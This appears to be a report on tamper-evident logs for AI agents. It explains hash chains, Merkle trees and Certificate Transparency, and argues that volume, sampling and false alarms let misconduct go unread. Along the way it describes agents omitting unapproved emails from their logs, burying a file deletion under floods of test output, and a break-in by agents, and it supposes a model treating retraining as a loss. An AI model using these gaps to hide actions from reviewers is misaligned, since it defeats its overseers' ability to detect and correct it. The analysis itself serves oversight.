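# Misconduct hidden in intact logs: volume, innocuous-looking entries and split actions

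## What a tamper-evident log is and what AI agents leave in it

A tamper-evident log is a record designed so that anyone who checks it can detect whether entries were later changed, deleted or reordered. The technique dates from the late 1990s. In 2026, engineers and researchers published several proposals to apply it to AI agents. In these systems, a language model works through a task over many steps by calling software tools, for instance to run commands, search a database or send email. The log is often the only evidence of what an agent did, so it matters whether anyone has rewritten it.

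Misconduct can still go unnoticed in a log that nobody has altered. A reviewer, a person who reads records to judge conduct, may have far more entries than they have time to read. The entries that record a harmful act may look like routine work. The act may also be split across several sessions (continuous runs of an agent, each from its instructions to its end), so that no single session shows all of it. Because of how it works, tamper evidence helps with none of these problems.

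### What an agent's log holds

A transcript is the record of one session. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) sorts a transcript's contents into messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. The paper is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test. The transcript opens with that instruction. The model writes some reasoning and then requests a tool call to run the test. The harness, the software around the model, runs the test and records the output in the transcript. The model then requests an edit, and the harness makes it. After dozens of these exchanges, the model writes a closing summary stating that the bug is fixed and the tests pass.

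| Entry | Whose words it holds | What a reader gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user, the operator or another agent | The task |
| Tool call | The model | The action the agent requested, with its arguments |
| Tool result | The tool, as filed by the harness | What came back |
| Visible reasoning | The model | What the model wrote while working |
| Closing summary | The model | The agent's own account of the session |
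| System event | The harness | Session starts, permission changes and the like |

The harness normally writes all of these into the file, no matter whose words they are. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, a study of who can check an agent's record, call the agent's own words "narration". For example, the line "tests pass" in the agent's closing summary is narration. The test program's output a few entries earlier is better evidence, though the reader still relies on the harness to have recorded it correctly. Visible reasoning is also narration, and it may be missing. Birkholz and colleagues note that some agents expose none and some model providers encrypt it, so the reader finds an empty entry.

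### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its digest. The same text always gives the same digest, but changing a single character gives a quite different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.

In a hash chain, each entry carries the digest of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, another IETF draft, gives the rule in one line:

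prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

The logging software puts the previous record in a standard form (JCS), so that the same content always yields the same bytes. It then computes the record's digest with the hash function SHA-256 and stores the digest in the new record as 64 characters. Here is a chain of four entries, with invented digests cut to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Stored digest of the previous entry |
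|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction: pay invoice 88 | none |
| 2 | Tool call: transfer £500 to account A | 7c1e |
| 3 | Tool result: transfer accepted | b940 |
| 4 | Summary: invoice 88 paid | 2fd3 |

Now suppose someone changes £500 to £50 in entry 2. A checker computes the digest of the altered entry and gets, say, 91aa, but entry 3 holds b940. To hide the mismatch, the forger writes 91aa into entry 3. That changes entry 3's digest, which no longer matches the 2fd3 in entry 4, so the forger has to alter entry 4 as well. Swapping two entries also creates a mismatch, as does deleting entry 2, because entry 3 still holds b940 but now follows entry 1, whose digest is 7c1e.

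The chain is vulnerable at its end because there is no fifth entry to check entry 4 against. A forger who repairs entries 3 and 4 therefore has a chain that passes every test. The only sign of the forgery is that the latest digest, that of entry 4, has changed. Anyone who recorded the old digest can detect this, but nobody can if the only copy is held by whoever keeps the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents with a chained table of decisions, acknowledges that if a privileged user rewrites the whole table, the change is detectable only against a digest stored elsewhere.

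In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed every reordering, but it missed edits and deletions at one position, the final event. It also missed all ten forks, in which the keeper shows different people different histories, each consistent by itself. Comparing the log with digests published outside it caught every fork.

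Pairing a log keeper with an outside party goes back to Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* and its journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). They consider a machine that an attacker might take over and that is occasionally in contact with a trusted machine. The two machines share a secret key at the start. After each entry, the exposed machine hashes the key into a new key and destroys the old one, so an attacker who arrives later finds only the current key and cannot forge earlier entries. The attacker can still delete those entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion at the next contact. Schneier and Kelsey add that no method can protect entries made after the takeover, because the machine will log "whatever the attacker wants it to write".

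### Merkle trees

Checking a chain means working through all of it, but a Merkle tree lets someone check a single entry, or compare an old version of the log with a new one, using a few digests.

The same four entries have digests a, b, c and d. Hashing a with b gives ab, and hashing c with d gives cd. Hashing ab with cd gives the root, which depends on all four entries. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the keeper hands over the entry and two digests, a and cd. The checker computes b from the entry, hashes a with b to get ab, hashes ab with cd, and compares the result with a root obtained from someone else. This is an inclusion proof, and each doubling of the log adds only one digest to it. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging agents' actions at the operating-system level, cites an earlier result in which a log of 80 million events needed a 3-kilobyte proof.

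A consistency proof shows that a longer log extends a shorter one. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root together with one digest, efgh, that covers the four new entries. The keeper supplies efgh, and a checker who kept the old root hashes the two together. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Logs of uneven length need a few more digests, but the idea is the same. Certificate Transparency, the public log system for website certificates, works this way.

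Both proofs are only as reliable as the root the checker compares against, so the outside party is needed here too. It can be a timestamping service, a public log, locked storage under someone else's control or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one 32-byte root on a blockchain for every 100 events, at a projected $2.30 per 100,000 events. Entries written since the last published root stay exposed to tampering until the next one, a window of about 100 seconds if the agent produces one event a second. A log that an organisation keeps entirely to itself may be tamper-evident in form, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator.

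### What the guarantee covers

If someone outside the keeper's control holds the latest digest as it stood at noon, any later change, deletion or reordering of entries written before noon will show. This is the only guarantee, and it assumes that the harness recorded every event accurately.

This report distinguishes four properties of a log. *Integrity* means nobody has altered the entries since the harness wrote them. *Completeness* means every event that belongs in the log has an entry. *Fidelity* means the entries describe events accurately. *Reviewability* means a reader can find, understand and use what the log holds.

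In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a hypothetical example to distinguish integrity from completeness. A firm's agent has a signed, hash-chained log, and the chain verifies. The log lists three emails with attachments sent to outside addresses in March, but the mail gateway, which every such email must pass through, lists four from the agent's account. The log has integrity, but if the agent sent the fourth email, it lacks completeness. Two changes to the example would show other failures, even though the chain would still verify. If an entry named the firm's lawyer as the recipient of an email that went to a newspaper, the log would lack fidelity. If the entries held only digests of the attachments, a reviewer could not tell which documents left the firm, and the log would lack reviewability.

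Zhao and colleagues also prove that no improvement to the chain can close the first gap. Suppose that in one case an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In another case it also sends a third without approval and leaves that one out of its log. The log, its signatures and any digests that outsiders hold are identical in both cases. A check based only on these must give the same result each time, so it can never safely confirm that a person approved every email. Confirming that requires a record that the agent and its operators do not write.

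Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding tool, and made the tool falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28. They also found faulty records from unmodified software. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections, for this or one other reason, occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Faulty records were a minority overall, 33 of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues compared with an outside account, and nearly all came from SWE-agent. A reader can't identify them from the records alone.

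### Where the 2026 proposals put their effort

Most of Sharif's draft, written with the logging duty in the European Union's AI Act in mind, deals with integrity. It specifies the standard form, the hash, the signature and each step of the chain check, and advises operators to store a digest of the whole session in a separate system. To protect privacy, it also bars raw inputs and outputs from the log, so tool arguments and reasoning appear only as digests. In Sharif's worked example of a payment, a reviewer can see that the agent called a sanctions-screening tool, that the call took 145 milliseconds and that the result was "clear", but not whom the tool screened. An operator who wants the raw data has to store it elsewhere.

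An IETF working-group draft on agent identity has a similar imbalance. According to Zhao and colleagues, it requires tamper-evident audit records, but its seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested and not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit with this problem, where the log has an entry for a database call but holds neither the query nor the data returned. The paper calls this low "record fidelity". Such an entry may still be entirely true, so in the terms above the fault is one of reviewability.

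Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an "explicit non-goal", and their recorder protects only the events that reach it. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) puts an independent custodian in charge of the signed records, which addresses the concern about trusting the log's keeper. Slides presenting the Birkholz draft at an IETF meeting included the stronger claim of "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". A signature can show that a record has not changed since it was signed, but it does not prove that the record matches what happened. The Birkholz draft also provides for remote attestation, in which a machine supplies evidence of the software it is running. That would give a reader some grounds to trust the recorder.

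This emphasis is reasonable, since most deployed systems lack even integrity. Only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Protecting integrity also adds little delay. The full recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with almost any tool call.

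Some of the 2026 work does address the other properties. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) complain that existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events without showing who delegated what to whom, or what the user intended. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event separate fields for the proposed action, the policy check, the human approval and the effects, which makes searches more precise. In a simulated incident, a text search of plain logs for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the structured field returned just the correct one.

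The best-tested way to check that a log is complete and faithful is what Dai and colleagues call a second writer, a separate process that logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, along with every program the harness starts. A mechanical comparison of the two records then shows what the harness left out, which appears only in the second writer's log, and what it invented or changed, which appears only in its own. On 84 runs, under rules fixed before the runs began, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations, and the check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. This is strong evidence for short coding tasks, since no run lasted longer than seven minutes. A reviewer can believe a record that passes the comparison, but the record is no shorter, and someone still has to read it and recognise any misconduct in it.

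## Why an intact log does not ensure detection

A company that gives its agents a tamper-evident log might reason like this:

1. If an agent misbehaves, the log will hold an entry for what it did.
2. Nobody can alter or delete that entry without leaving a trace.
3. Therefore someone will find the misconduct.

The first premise is doubtful, as the replies missing from SWE-agent's records show. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about a file and the conclusion is about what people do with it. The argument needs three more premises: that someone selects the entry for reading, recognises that it records misconduct, and acts on it.

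Suppose an agent that pays invoices sends £500 to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. The log records the transfer and every digest matches, so the log is intact. A reviewer still has to open that session, out of perhaps several thousand that week, and notice that the account number is wrong. The reviewer then has to reach somebody with the authority to stop the agent and recover the money.

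### Detection as a product of four probabilities

The chance of catching an act of misconduct is the product of four probabilities:

P(caught) = P(preserved) × P(selected | preserved) × P(recognised | selected) × P(acted on | recognised)

The vertical bar means "given". "Preserved" means that the harness wrote an accurate entry and nobody has since removed or changed it without being noticed. Each later term assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so P(recognised | selected) is the chance that a reviewer who opens the entry recognises the misconduct it records.

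Here is an example with invented numbers. The log preserves 99% of harmful acts, reviewers open 4% of the entries, they recognise 70% of the misconduct they read, and someone acts on 90% of what they recognise:

0.99 × 0.04 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.025

Out of 1,000 harmful acts, the log preserves 990. Reviewers open the entries for about 40 of those, recognise 28 as misconduct and act on 25, so the company catches 2.5% of the misconduct.

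| Change to the example | Chance of catching the act |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.49% |
| Perfect preservation (0.99 becomes 1) | 2.52% |
| Perfect action (0.9 becomes 1) | 2.77% |
| Perfect recognition (0.7 becomes 1) | 3.56% |
| Selection doubled (0.04 becomes 0.08) | 4.99% |
| Reviewers open everything (0.04 becomes 1) | 62.37% |

If a step works with probability f, making it perfect multiplies the chance of detection by 1/f. That factor is 1.01 for preservation and 25 for selection. The chance of detection is the product of the steps' probabilities, so it can't exceed the smallest of them. A company whose reviewers open 4% of entries will therefore catch at most 4% of misconduct, however good its cryptography and reviewers are.

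Improving preservation helps little in this example only because it starts at 0.99. If the wrongdoer can edit the log at will, preservation might be 0.1, and raising it to 0.99 would multiply the company's chance of detecting the misconduct by almost ten. In that case, a tamper-evident log would be the company's most useful improvement. After that, most further improvement has to come from better review.

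The factors also affect each other. If the same reviewers open twice as many entries, they have half as long for each, and if that lowers recognition from 0.7 to 0.35, the company has gained nothing. Choosing entries by automatic alarm has a similar drawback. *Introduction to Interior and Exterior Sensors* (Bishop, 2008), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, gives the chance of detecting an intruder at a guarded site as the chance that a sensor responds times the chance that someone assesses the alarm correctly. Bishop warns that too many nuisance alarms could make the people assessing them complacent. A more sensitive sensor can therefore raise the first chance and lower the second.

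*AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), makes a related distinction between the risk that a sample misrepresents the accounts and "nonsampling risk", which covers everything else that can go wrong. An auditor can check every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement, because the procedure was the wrong one or the auditor didn't recognise the misstatement in the document. In the table's last row, reviewers open every entry and the company still misses more than a third of the misconduct.

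### How Certificate Transparency works

Website security offers a real test of the argument, with public logs built on the Merkle trees described earlier.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser or operating system has a list of authorities it trusts. In principle, any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any site, even if the site's owner never asked for one. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates.

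Certificate Transparency was the response. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public, append-only logs. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log, typically within 24 hours. The major browsers require timestamps from two logs before they accept a certificate. Services called monitors download the new entries and alert site owners to certificates that cover their sites. A certificate that an authority issued to an impostor can look just like a genuine one, so often only the site owner can tell that they never requested it.

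The system's designers did not promise that anyone would check the logs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *RFC 9162*, the second version of the specification, that the logs don't prevent wrongly issued certificates but let interested parties detect them. They call what those parties then do with the information "beyond the scope of this document".

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) formalizes this. It uses an automated proof tool to determine when the system can identify whoever is responsible for a false certificate. The system can do so if the logs and the monitor are honest, but this result covers only certificates that somebody active has checked. The model also allows for a monitor that "sleeps", meaning it receives a false certificate and does nothing. In terms of the product above, preservation and selection succeed in that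 case, but action fails.

Selection can also fail, even when the monitor is diligent. *SoK* (2023), a survey of systems built on public logs, notes that monitors are not guaranteed to fetch every certificate, so a fraudulent one may be in the log unnoticed.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Millions of devices use it. Anyone impersonating it could see which sites people were looking up and send them to the wrong ones. To do that over an encrypted connection, an impostor would need a certificate for 1.1.1.1.

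Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian financial agency that is also a certificate authority, issued twelve such certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina revoked five within about half an hour, but the other seven stayed valid for nine days to more than three months. All twelve were in logs that anyone could read.

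Few organisations were better placed to notice than Cloudflare, which operates some of these logs and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to unexpected certificates. Cloudflare admitted to three failures in monitoring its own domains:

- Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- Even if the alerts had arrived, it had not set up enough filtering to make them usable. It manages so many names and certificates that its staff could not keep up by hand.
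- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

Noise was also a problem for Cloudflare's customers. Yang and Nakarikanti's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* reports that in August 2026 Cloudflare began filtering its own routine renewals out of their alerts. The alerts are off by default, according to the product's documentation, *Certificate Transparency Monitoring*, but the certificates go into the public logs whether or not a customer turns the alerts on.

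Outsiders eventually picked out the certificates. On 1 September 2025 someone posted about a possible unauthorised certificate on Hacker News, a discussion site. On 2 September Cloudflare received a report through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and misjudged it. Early the next day it misjudged a second report. Later that morning its staff picked up a report on a public mailing list, and just after noon they declared an incident, 31 hours after the first HackerOne report. In *Incident Report*, posted to a Mozilla mailing list that day, Zhang (2025) identified three of the certificates that were still valid.

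The HackerOne reports show how the later steps can fail even when selection succeeds. The reports had already singled out the suspicious certificates, so Cloudflare did not have to search for them. Cloudflare says only that its procedure for sorting reports delayed the response. The person handling a report may not have understood it (a failure of recognition), or may have understood it but sent it to the wrong place (a failure of action).

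Cloudflare's system raised no alerts for numerical addresses, so it missed all twelve certificates for the same reason, and the extra certificates did not make an alert more likely. If each certificate had had an independent 2.5% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 26%.

Fina's sampling had a similar gap. In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic tells other certificate experts that Fina checked its certificates by sampling, but that by an oversight the sample did not include test certificates. The twelve were test certificates, so Fina's auditors could not have selected them, however large the sample. The PCAOB standard guards against this by requiring that every item in the population have an opportunity to be selected.

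### Luck, and the absence of concealment

Nobody is known to have hidden anything in this case. Fina said its staff entered the wrong addresses while testing its systems. It also said that the private keys, which an impostor would have needed, never left its control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Both organisations responsible for catching the mistake therefore missed it, even though it was unconcealed and was repeated in public logs over eighteen months.

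Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one" because the certificates might never have been logged. Browsers require logging, but most of the software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 does not. Fina was on Microsoft's list of trusted authorities, though not on the default lists of Chrome, Android, Apple or Mozilla. In March 2026, *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation* (Goodley, 2026) still described a Microsoft-approved list of logs as a future addition.

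Fina probably regarded publishing the certificates in the logs as normal. In a statement quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, it gave the wrong addresses as the error and described publication as standard procedure. Perincic also writes that Fina logs almost all its certificates. The exceptions were 33 valid certificates of one specialised type. Fina was less clear when it wrote to Cloudflare that an error had occurred when staff entered the addresses "and as such they were published" in the logs, which can be read as calling the publication an error. Cloudflare was unsure whether Fina meant this and replied that publishing test certificates is no mistake.

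Test certificates were a gap in logging elsewhere too. DigiCert, another certificate authority, announced in April 2026 that from June it would log all its public certificates, including test certificates, citing Chrome's rules. Those rules don't pressure an authority that Chrome doesn't trust anyway.

After the incident, Cloudflare searched the logs for all its names and concluded that Fina's certificates were the only unauthorised ones. That search would have missed any certificate that an authority had not logged, like the fourth email in Zhao and colleagues' example.

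The certificates were found because strangers could read the Certificate Transparency logs. Fina revoked the last of them within a day of the incident being declared, so the episode could fairly be called a success for Certificate Transparency. But a company's record of its agents is normally private, so if its own reviewers miss something, there is no outside volunteer to post about it on a mailing list. The case therefore probably makes misconduct in an ordinary agent log seem more likely to be detected than it is.

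### Does an intact log deter misconduct?

A log could also be worth having even if reviewers rarely catch misconduct, because people who know that a permanent record exists may decide not to risk it.

Suppose an act brings a gain G if nobody catches it. If someone does, the wrongdoer forfeits the gain and suffers a loss L. With a probability p of being caught, the expected payoff is

(1 − p)G − pL

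This is negative when p(G + L) is greater than G, which gives the condition for deterrence:

p > G/(G + L)

If the loss is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of being caught is the break-even point, and anything higher deters. At the worked example's 2.5% chance, the loss must be more than 39 times the gain to deter. A bookkeeper tempted to steal £500 would risk a career and perhaps prison, which is easily enough. For a theft of £500,000, the loss would have to be worth more than £19.5 million to them, and few people have that much to lose. If the wrongdoer keeps the gain even after being caught, as someone who has already sold a secret does, the threshold rises to G/L, which is harder still to meet.

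Since p is the product of all four probabilities, deterrence depends on review as well. More precisely, it depends on the wrongdoer's estimate of p, which a prominent log might raise above the true figure. The effect may not last once people break the rules and nothing happens.

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports a trial among staff who had looked at patient records without authorisation. Employees did so repeatedly if left unchecked, but an email warning after the first offence was 95% effective in preventing another. The researchers could count repeat offences with or without a warning, so a record of the access existed in both cases. A sign that somebody was reading that record changed employees' behaviour. The trial was not randomised, and the researchers caution that the result may not carry over to other settings, let alone to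 software.

It is hard to say what L would be for an AI agent. An agent has no salary or reputation, and its session will end whether or not anyone objects. If L is zero, the threshold G/(G + L) equals 1, and the act is worthwhile unless detection is certain. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves, but this counts toward L only if the prospect of it affects what the model does. A model that pursues only its current task has no later loss to consider, but one with goals that extend beyond the session might treat retraining as a large loss, and the condition would then apply to it much as it does to the bookkeeper.

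The calculation also assumes that someone is weighing the consequences. According to Fina, its staff were running a routine test and did not realise they were doing anything wrong, so no penalty would have deterred them. The same is true of an agent that deletes the wrong files because it misread an instruction.

Deterrence makes more sense for the people around an agent than for the agent itself. A company that deploys an agent can lose money, customers and lawsuits, so a log that it can't quietly rewrite gives it a reason to supervise the agent properly. The less likely a regulator, a court or a customer is to read the log, the weaker that reason is. Developers can also train a model on misconduct, but only if reviewers find it. This training might make misconduct rarer even if the model never considers the risk of being caught.

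### Can someone read the log later?

The better argument for an intact log is that, if the operator keeps it, a reviewer can return to it months later with a specific question. Tamper evidence gives good grounds for trusting that the entries haven't changed. This worked well in the Fina case, where Cloudflare had a list of nine of the certificates fifteen minutes after it declared an incident.

Other people also found more certificates once they knew where to look. By the evening after Zhang's post, mailing list readers had found a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others for private network addresses and malformed names. These too had been in public logs all along. Fina later counted 13 certificates in its incident report, twelve for 1.1.1.1 and one for 2.2.2.2.

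Later reading can change the arithmetic a great deal. Return to the example in which reviewers routinely open 4% of entries. Suppose that 30% of harmful acts cause damage that someone notices, that this always prompts a search of the log, and that the search reaches the right entry 90% of the time. For those acts the chance of selection rises to

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.904

and with the other three factors unchanged, the chance of catching the act rises from 2.5% to about 56%. It would probably be higher still, since a reader who knows what to look for is more likely to recognise it. Across all harmful acts, the company now catches about 19%.

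All of that improvement is in the 30% that left visible damage. For the other 70% the chance is still 2.5%, because nobody has a reason to go back to the log. If an agent wipes a database, people will notice and investigate, but if it copies a customer list to an outside address, everything may go on working normally. Later reading therefore helps least with acts like the second, where the company depends on the log because it may be the only sign that anything happened.

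So something has to prompt the search, such as damage, a complaint, an outside tip or a related incident. OpenAI, for example, went back through its agents' records after their break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. A company can also schedule searches of old records, or rerun them whenever it gets a better search tool. This removes the need for luck but takes up reviewers' time. In the Fina case, a stranger's curiosity prompted the search more than eighteen months after the first certificate.

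If someone had questioned the first certificate in February 2024, Fina might never have issued the other eleven. Three of the twelve were still valid when Zhang wrote, so an impostor with the private key for one of them could still have used it against people whose software trusted Fina.

Evidence outside the log had also become hard or impossible to get. Cloudflare searched historical routing data for signs that anyone had diverted traffic meant for 1.1.1.1 and found none. But an attacker between a user and Cloudflare could have intercepted traffic without Cloudflare seeing anything. The logs recorded when Fina issued the certificates but not how anyone had used them. Cloudflare also could not check Fina's account of the private keys, which Fina said no longer existed.

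An agent's operator faces the same limits. A reviewer who finds the £500 transfer eighteen months later can tell which session sent it and to which account. By then the money is probably gone, and the agent may have paid the same account every month since.

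## How volume hides an entry

In the last section's worked example, reviewers opened only 4% of the entries, and this limited detection more than anything else. Reviewers can read only so many entries in a given time, so the share they open shrinks as the agents write more. How much the extra entries reduce detection depends mostly on how the team searches.

### Volume from work and volume meant to hide

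Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016), in *Managing Opacity*, separate visibility from transparency. Information is visible when someone has recorded it and approved its release, and outsiders can get it without too much skill or effort. An organisation is transparent when outsiders can follow how it reached a decision. Stohl and colleagues argue that past some point more visibility reduces transparency, contrary to the usual assumption, because readers can't cope with the quantity. In *inadvertent opacity*, the important information gets lost in the volume, though nobody means to hide it. In *strategic opacity*, someone who has to disclose information releases so much that readers spend their time on the unimportant parts. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how common either is.

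One of its examples resembles an agent's log. In the early 1970s the library of the London School of Economics had three catalogues, and the third listed books only in the order they had arrived, so anyone looking for a title in it had to work through the list. A log has the same order, and a hash chain makes that order permanent, though a reviewer can still sort a copy.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, apply both kinds of opacity to software that makes decisions about people, such as those on credit or welfare. They warn against recording everything indiscriminately, and want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will judge the decision. They also describe "unwitting opacity", where the people running a system fail to record something because they don't realise it will matter. Avoiding recording too much makes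 recording too little more likely, and vice versa. For AI agents, recording too little is probably the worse mistake, because nobody knows in advance what form the misconduct will take, and an operator can filter a log that holds too much but can't recover an entry that the harness never wrote.

The log alone rarely shows whether an agent produced so much output by accident or on purpose. Suppose a coding agent runs a test suite 400 times in one session, each run prints 500 lines, and partway through the agent deletes a file outside its working folder. It may have been rerunning unreliable tests, or it may have produced the output to bury the deletion. The entries would be the same in both cases, because the log records each tool call's action and arguments but not the motive. The agent might state a motive in its visible reasoning, but that is its own account.

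A reviewer can get better evidence of motive by checking how much output other sessions produced on the same task, whether the instruction called for so many runs, and whether the burst began just before the deletion. This evidence is still circumstantial, because a stuck agent may well produce a lot of output and also do strange things. Motive matters after the deletion is found, when the company has to decide whether to fix a noisy tool or stop using the model, but it doesn't affect the chance of finding the deletion.

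### Reading at random

Suppose a log has N entries, k of them record misconduct, and reviewers read n entries picked at random. The chance that they read at least one of the k is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only harmless entries. This is the hypergeometric formula. When N is much larger than n and k, a simpler formula gives almost the same answer:

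P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

If reviewers read a random sample of n of a log's N entries, they miss any given bad entry with probability 1 − n/N. If the log contains k bad entries, they miss all of them with probability roughly (1 − n/N)^k.

Suppose a log contains 20 bad entries and reviewers read 2,000 entries a day, chosen at random. If the log has one million entries, their chance of reading at least one bad entry in a day is 1 − 0.998^20, or 3.9%. If it has ten million, the chance is 1 − 0.9998^20, or 0.4%. The exact formula gives the same percentages. For an even chance, reviewers would need to read about 34,000 entries of the smaller log, which would take 17 working days, or about 340,000 of the larger one, which would take 170.

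This assumes that the extra nine million entries are all harmless. If the company has simply grown tenfold, and misconduct has grown with it to 200 bad entries, the chance of reading at least one is still 3.9%. That chance depends on the sample size multiplied by the base rate, the share of all entries that record misconduct. The base rate is 20 per million in both cases, so reviewers come across misconduct as often as before the company grew. But the chance that they read any particular bad entry has fallen from 0.2% to 0.02%, so many more bad entries go unread.

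Reviewers also seldom read isolated entries, because a single tool call is hard to interpret without the entries around it. Suppose the million entries come from 10,000 sessions of 100 entries each, and all 20 bad ones are in the same session. Reading 20 whole sessions at random also covers 2,000 entries, but the chance of opening the right session is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. A reviewer who does open it sees all 20 bad entries in context and is more likely to understand them. Reading the riskiest sessions first would improve these odds, if reviewers can identify them.

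### Screening with automatic alarms

A screen is a program that checks every entry and flags the suspicious ones, so that reviewers have to read only those. Its weakness is false alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considers a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day. Axelsson assumes two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which makes 20 bad records in a million, the same base rate as above.

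Suppose a screen flags 99% of bad entries and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In the log of one million entries, it raises about 20 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in fifty is true. In the log of ten million, there are still about 20 true alarms but 10,000 false ones. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(bad | alarm) = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of bad entries that the screen flags, and f is the share of harmless entries that it flags. People who hear that a screen is 99% accurate tend to expect most of its alarms to be right. This mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, comes from leaving b out of the calculation.

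| Screen | True share of alarms, 1 million entries | True share of alarms, 10 million entries |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 99% of bad entries and 0.1% of harmless ones | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Flags 100% of bad entries and 0.1% of harmless ones | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Flags 99% of bad entries and 0.01% of harmless ones | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Flags 99% of bad entries and 0.001% of harmless ones | 66.4% | 16.5% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold changes the figures far more than catching the last 1% of bad entries. If a log grows ten times as long, the screen needs a tenth of the false-alarm rate to keep the number of false alarms the same. Axelsson concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor in intrusion detection, and called for a rate of about 1 in 100,000. Several of the detectors with published test results had rates ten to a thousand times higher, though the best came close. The same arithmetic still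 applies, but those results are more than 25 years old and are weak evidence of how current screens perform.

A screen is far better than no screen, even when 99.8% of its alarms are false. Reviewers who can read 2,000 entries can check all 1,020 alarms in the smaller log, which include nearly every bad entry. In the larger log they can read only a fifth of the 10,020 alarms, but that fifth will contain about four bad entries on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is about 99%. If they read 2,000 entries from the same log at random, that chance is 0.4%.

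The trouble comes next, when the reviewer has to recognize four real cases among 2,000 alarms, perhaps after dismissing several hundred in a row. Axelsson thought operators would stop trusting a detector at a much lower rate of false alarms, and cited research on plant control rooms suggesting that even 50% was too high. Nobody had run such experiments in computer security at the time.

A second screen that checked only the first screen's alarms could help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first screen's, it would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about one and keep nearly all the true ones. In practice, both screens are likely to wrongly flag the same odd but harmless entries, so the second would remove fewer false alarms.

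### Searching for a known pattern

Suppose a supplier complains that a payment never arrived, and the bank gives the company the receiving account's number. A reviewer can search the log for that number. The search checks every entry, so it will find the number if the harness recorded it, whether the log has one million entries or ten million. In the sampling formula, n then equals N, and the chance of finding the entry is 1.

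The extra volume adds only computing time. A program that checks 100,000 entries a second needs 10 seconds for a log of 1 million entries and 100 seconds for one of 10 million. An index built in advance, listing the entries that contain each term, makes even that difference small.

A loose search pattern returns false alarms, as the plain text search did in Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incident, and a longer log would probably produce more of them. Searching for a full account number or querying a specific field avoids most of these false alarms.

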